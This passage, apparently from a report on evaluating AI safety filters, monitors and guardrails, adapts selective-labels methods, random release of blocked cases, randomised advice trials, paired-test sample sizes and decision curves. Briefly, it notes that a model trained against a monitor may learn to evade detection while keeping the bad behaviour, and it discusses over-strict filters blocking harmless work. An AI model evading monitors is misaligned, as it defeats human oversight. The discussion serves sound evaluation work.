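### Blocked cases have no visible outcome

When a filter blocks a request, nobody can see what would have happened without the block. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses this problem in bail decisions, where the court finds out whether a defendant would come back for the next hearing only if the judge releases them.

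*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. If loan officers had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the records showed whether the borrower repaid. But there was no repayment record for loans the system would have approved and the officers refused, because those loans were never made.

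AI filters have the same asymmetry. Logs can show that a filter is too lenient, because some of the requests it allows lead to harm, but not that it is too strict. A team that relies on its logs will keep finding more reasons to tighten the filter than to loosen it.

Guessing the missing outcomes from similar cases that went through is unreliable, because people often base decisions on unrecorded information. If a loan officer refuses someone who seemed evasive in an interview, an approved borrower with the same income isn't a fair substitute. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations that ignore such factors are misleading. When these factors are present, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values for some measures, and needs stronger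 assumptions to narrow it to one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences in how strict judges are. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another, with similar cases, releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, let an algorithm choose 10 more to detain, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. The court has records of what all these people did. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed a hearing, it chose better than the strict judge. This method, called contraction, can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

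### Releasing a few blocked cases at random

A more direct remedy is to let a small random share of blocked cases through. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe did this with its fraud filter. In his simplified example, the filter scores a million payments for risk and would normally block those above 50. Stripe instead lets through a random 5% of these high-scoring payments and waits to see which are fraudulent.

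Each released payment had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so it stands for 20 payments like it. Counting each case as 1 divided by its chance of release is called inverse-probability weighting.

| Risk score | Payments | Outcomes seen | Fraud seen | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or below | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

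The filter therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the random releases, Stripe would know about only the 10,000 frauds the filter missed.

The same figures show whether the filter is better than no filter. If it blocked every payment above 50, it would prevent about 80,000 frauds and stop about 20,000 honest payments. It would do more good than harm unless stopping an honest payment is more than four times as bad as allowing a fraud.

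With 5,000 releases, the estimate of 80,000 is accurate to within about 1,100. If Stripe had released only 50 payments and 40 had been fraudulent, the estimate would still be 80,000, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 69,000 to 91,000. However, getting the more accurate estimate by releasing 5,000 payments means allowing 4,000 frauds.

To reduce that cost, Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the cut-off, where the filter is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. A company might set a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud that it allows on purpose. But if it releases only 1 in 10,000 of the riskiest payments, each one counts as 10,000 and can swing the results, which is why Stripe's early estimates fluctuated.

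The released cases also have to be independent. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so Stripe would need to release or block the whole session. With an AI agent, the equivalent of a session is usually a whole run, because an action released halfway through can affect everything after it.

One set of releases can test many possible filters. For example, Stripe could calculate the effect of raising the cut-off from 50 to 62 without running another experiment. An AI company could use the same method for a filter against spam or off-topic questions, where a few mistaken releases would do little damage.

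### Randomising the advice instead of the decision

Releasing defendants at random would be much harder to justify than releasing card payments at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomised the advice instead. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to release arrested people without a deposit or require cash bail. The judge made every decision, but saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula only in a randomly selected share of cases.

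This design can show whether the advice reduced errors, even though nobody knows how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, came back to court | 600 | 570 |
| Released, did not come back | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail required | 250 | 300 |

The judge makes an error by releasing someone who won't come back, or by requiring bail from someone who would have come back anyway. Let G be the number of people in each group who would come back if released. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Subtracting the people who were released and came back leaves G − 600 unnecessary bail decisions without advice and G − 570 with it. G cancels out, so there are 30 more unnecessary bail decisions with advice. Wrongful releases fall by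 20, so the advice adds 10 errors per 1,000 people. The advice is still worth having if a wrongful release is more than 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary bail.

In the real trial, which covered 1,891 cases at the time of the analysis, the judge disagreed with the formula in 30.1% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 24.5% after seeing it. The advice therefore influenced some decisions but didn't significantly reduce errors.

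Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the formula would perform without a judge. The trial can give only a range, because the formula would have released some people whom the judge required to post bail, and the trial can't show how they would have behaved without that requirement. In the group without advice, these people made up 9.4% of cases. Either the judge or the formula was wrong about each of them, so the range for the difference in error rates could be up to 18.8 percentage points wide. Combining the two groups narrowed the range enough to show that the formula alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting violent crime, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily.

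A company could test a monitor in the same way by showing its verdict to human reviewers in a random half of cases. The reviewers would still decide every case, so the company wouldn't have to release anything they wanted to block. But the method only works if advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. It might not hold for a small team of reviewers who see a monitor's verdicts all day.

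### How many tasks are enough?

In a paired test, only the tasks whose outcomes change show which version is better. These discordant pairs are the recoveries and disruptions. McNemar's test checks whether the split between them is more uneven than coin flips would produce.

In one set of 100 questions, Vasudev and colleagues counted 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries. That is a net loss of four percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur 48% of the time even if the critic had no net effect.

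Let s be the share of tasks whose outcomes change and δ the net effect that the team wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

N = 7.85 × s / δ²

tasks. (Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a slightly more exact version that replaces s with s − δ².) For a four-point loss when 18% of outcomes change, that is about 880 tasks. Other cases look like this:

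| Net loss to detect | Tasks needed if 10% of outcomes change | Tasks needed if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,930 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |

Random variation between runs increases s, so an erratic agent needs a larger test. For the same reason, the size of a gain alone doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because fewer answers had changed.

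A 50-task pilot can easily miss a harmful oversight layer. If 10% of outcomes change, the team will see about five changes. Even if all five are disruptions, the result would not be significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would produce a five-to-nothing split in either direction 6% of the time.

A pilot in which ten outcomes change can detect harm only if at least nine of the changes are disruptions (successes turned into failures). If an oversight layer causes three disruptions for every recovery (a failure turned into a success) and lowers the success rate by 10 points, such a pilot would detect the harm only 24% of the time. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculates that reliably detecting a 3-to-1 split takes about 30 changed outcomes, or about 150 tasks if 20% of outcomes change.

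Three mistakes can make a test look stronger than it is. The first is using the wrong formula to calculate how many tasks are needed. Kotawala shows that comparing success rates of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 paired tasks in a typical case, but an easy misuse of popular calculators gives 515. The second is treating similar tasks as independent. When Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of unresolved comparisons between neighbouring models on one leaderboard rose from four to six out of nine. The third is checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look significant, which makes a false alarm more likely.

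An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle authorisation, reports a "noise fraction" along with the net change. This fraction reaches 0.5 when changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Showing that a layer is acceptable takes a different test. A small study will usually find no significant difference even when there is one, so the team should choose the largest loss it would accept, m, and test whether the real loss is smaller. Adapting a formula from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that developers have shrunk to run more cheaply, gives

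N = 6.2 × s / m²

If 20% of outcomes change and the team would accept a loss of up to two percentage points, the test needs about 3,100 tasks, assuming the oversight layer has no net effect. If the layer does slight harm, the test needs more.

### Comparing a monitor with acting on no one

These formulas give every error the same weight. Vickers and Elkin's decision curve analysis, which set biopsies against missed cancers in an earlier example, shows how the verdict changes with the weights. Vickers and colleagues define the net benefit of a test for n people in terms equivalent to

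net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk at which a person would choose to act. It follows from how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of someone who considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure. That person should act when the risk is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%.

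Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero, so a test with a negative net benefit is worse than no test. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* explains that the highest possible net benefit is the share of people who have the condition.

The same method works for a monitor. Imagine 1,000 agent runs, 50 of them dangerous. A monitor stops 40 of the dangerous runs and 190 of the harmless ones. The net benefit, in dangerous runs stopped per 1,000, depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

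| A miss is this many times as bad | Use the monitor | Stop every run | Stop no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −23 | −267 | 0 |
| 10 | 21 | −45 | 0 |
| 50 | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| 200 | 39 | 45 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these values as t changes. The monitor is the best choice if a miss is between about 5 and 76 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the team should let every run continue, and above it, the agent is too dangerous to use even with the monitor.

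The calculation assumes that stopping a dangerous run always prevents the harm. If stopping works only half the time, the monitor prevents harm in 20 runs, not 40, and a miss has to be 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm before the monitor is better than no monitor. A team that has measured recoveries and disruptions should therefore use those in place of true and false positives.

### The catastrophe that the test doesn't contain

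One strong objection from defenders of a strict layer is that routine cases quickly reveal the harm it does but almost never include the catastrophe it exists to prevent. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The layer will then appear to do only harm, and the team may remove it just before it is needed.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because a company can't give people help with biological weapons to see what they do with it. Inverse-probability weighting also fails, because it needs every kind of case to have some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely realistic. Cases that people always reject never appear among the known outcomes, so weighting can't represent them.

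Testers can run the layer on a set that contains many more dangerous cases than real traffic does. Planting dangerous commands among permission prompts uses the same idea. If a filter catches 180 of 200 dangerous requests, its catch rate on requests like these is probably between 85% and 93%. But the test doesn't measure how many real requests are dangerous, and real attackers may try things the testers didn't think of.

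A sandbox can show what a blocked action would have done. If a guardrail stops an agent from running a command, the team can run that command in a disposable copy of the project. This works well for detecting deleted files and broken software. It can't show what a person would have done with dangerous information, and the copy may lack the connections to other systems that would have made a mistake serious.

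The team can also calculate how much prevention would justify the measured cost, as in the example of Fable 5's classifiers. If a layer costs users $50 million a year in lost work and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the layer must reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 20,000. The calculation gives experts a specific claim to dispute, though it doesn't show whether the layer achieves that reduction.

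Finally, experts can review a random sample of blocked cases and judge how many were harmless. They should see these mixed with allowed cases and without the layer's decisions, which could influence them. Such reviews are cheap and don't expose anyone to danger. But experts may disagree about requests that could have good or bad uses, and they can't tell whether a blocked user gave up or found another tool.

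Combining these methods can cover much of the gap. Say a filter blocks 10,000 requests a day. Experts write rules that mark 500 of them as too dangerous to release, and the company releases a random 2% of the rest, or 190. If 186 of these prove harmless, about 9,300 of the 9,500 lower-risk blocks were probably mistakes. The company could then narrow the filter for the lower-risk requests and keep blocking the 500. This depends on the rules marking every grave case, so the company should test them on the enriched set before releasing anything.

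The objection is a good reason not to remove a layer just because a live hold-out contained no disasters. It is a weaker reason for the layer to block as much as it does, as with Fable 5's wide safety margin, and for many of the blocks a company can measure the harm safely.

### Effects that take months to appear

People change their behaviour once they are used to a layer of oversight. A one-hour test of permission prompts would miss users who switch the prompts off in their third week. Anthropic notes that its sandbox, the safe way to avoid prompts, needed new settings for each added capability, whereas bypass mode, the unsafe way, took a single command-line option. When the unsafe way around a layer is easier, a test should record how many people take it.

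To capture such effects, a team has to randomise people instead of individual actions. If every user sees prompts for a random half of commands, they may all get tired of prompts, and comparing the two halves won't show it. The team should also measure outcomes several times, such as after one week and after three months, and count people in their original groups even if they switch the oversight layer off.

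A layer can also gradually spoil the data that its owners need to improve it. Manapat describes retraining a fraud model after a year of blocking payments with an earlier version. The new model did much worse in testing, and changes in criminals' behaviour weren't enough to explain the drop. The earlier model had removed much of the fraud from the data. Permanently letting through a small random sample of the items the layer would block helps with this and shows whether its error rates are changing.

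Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection without giving up the bad behaviour.

### A short protocol

A team should write down its plan before seeing any results. For a guardrail on a coding agent, the plan might look like this:

1. **Outcome.** Count the tasks that the agent finishes safely. Record unsafe results separately, and decide in advance how many unfinished tasks each kind is worth.
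2. **Baseline.** Run the same agent on the same tasks without the guardrail, in disposable copies of each project. Run this baseline twice to measure chance variation. Use ordinary tasks in realistic proportions, and test dangerous ones as a separate set.
3. **Harm threshold.** Keep the guardrail only if the results rule out a loss of more than two points on ordinary tasks, or a larger loss that its measured benefit on dangerous tasks would justify. If 20% of outcomes change, this takes about 3,100 ordinary tasks. Treat an unclear result as a reason to test more, not as a pass.
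4. **Stopping rule.** Check once, halfway through, and stop if there is strong evidence of harm, such as a p-value below 0.005. Name the outcomes and groups that the check will cover, and give the decision to someone who didn't build the guardrail.
5. **Subgroups.** Choose the types of task and user in advance and report results for each. *Qistas* labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and gives a range without a verdict, a rule built into its software so that nobody can quietly drop it.
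6. **Audit.** Check the scoring of a random sample of tasks, including those where the outcome didn't change.
7. **After launch.** Keep a small hold-out for low-risk tasks, track how many people switch the guardrail off, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the guardrail changes.
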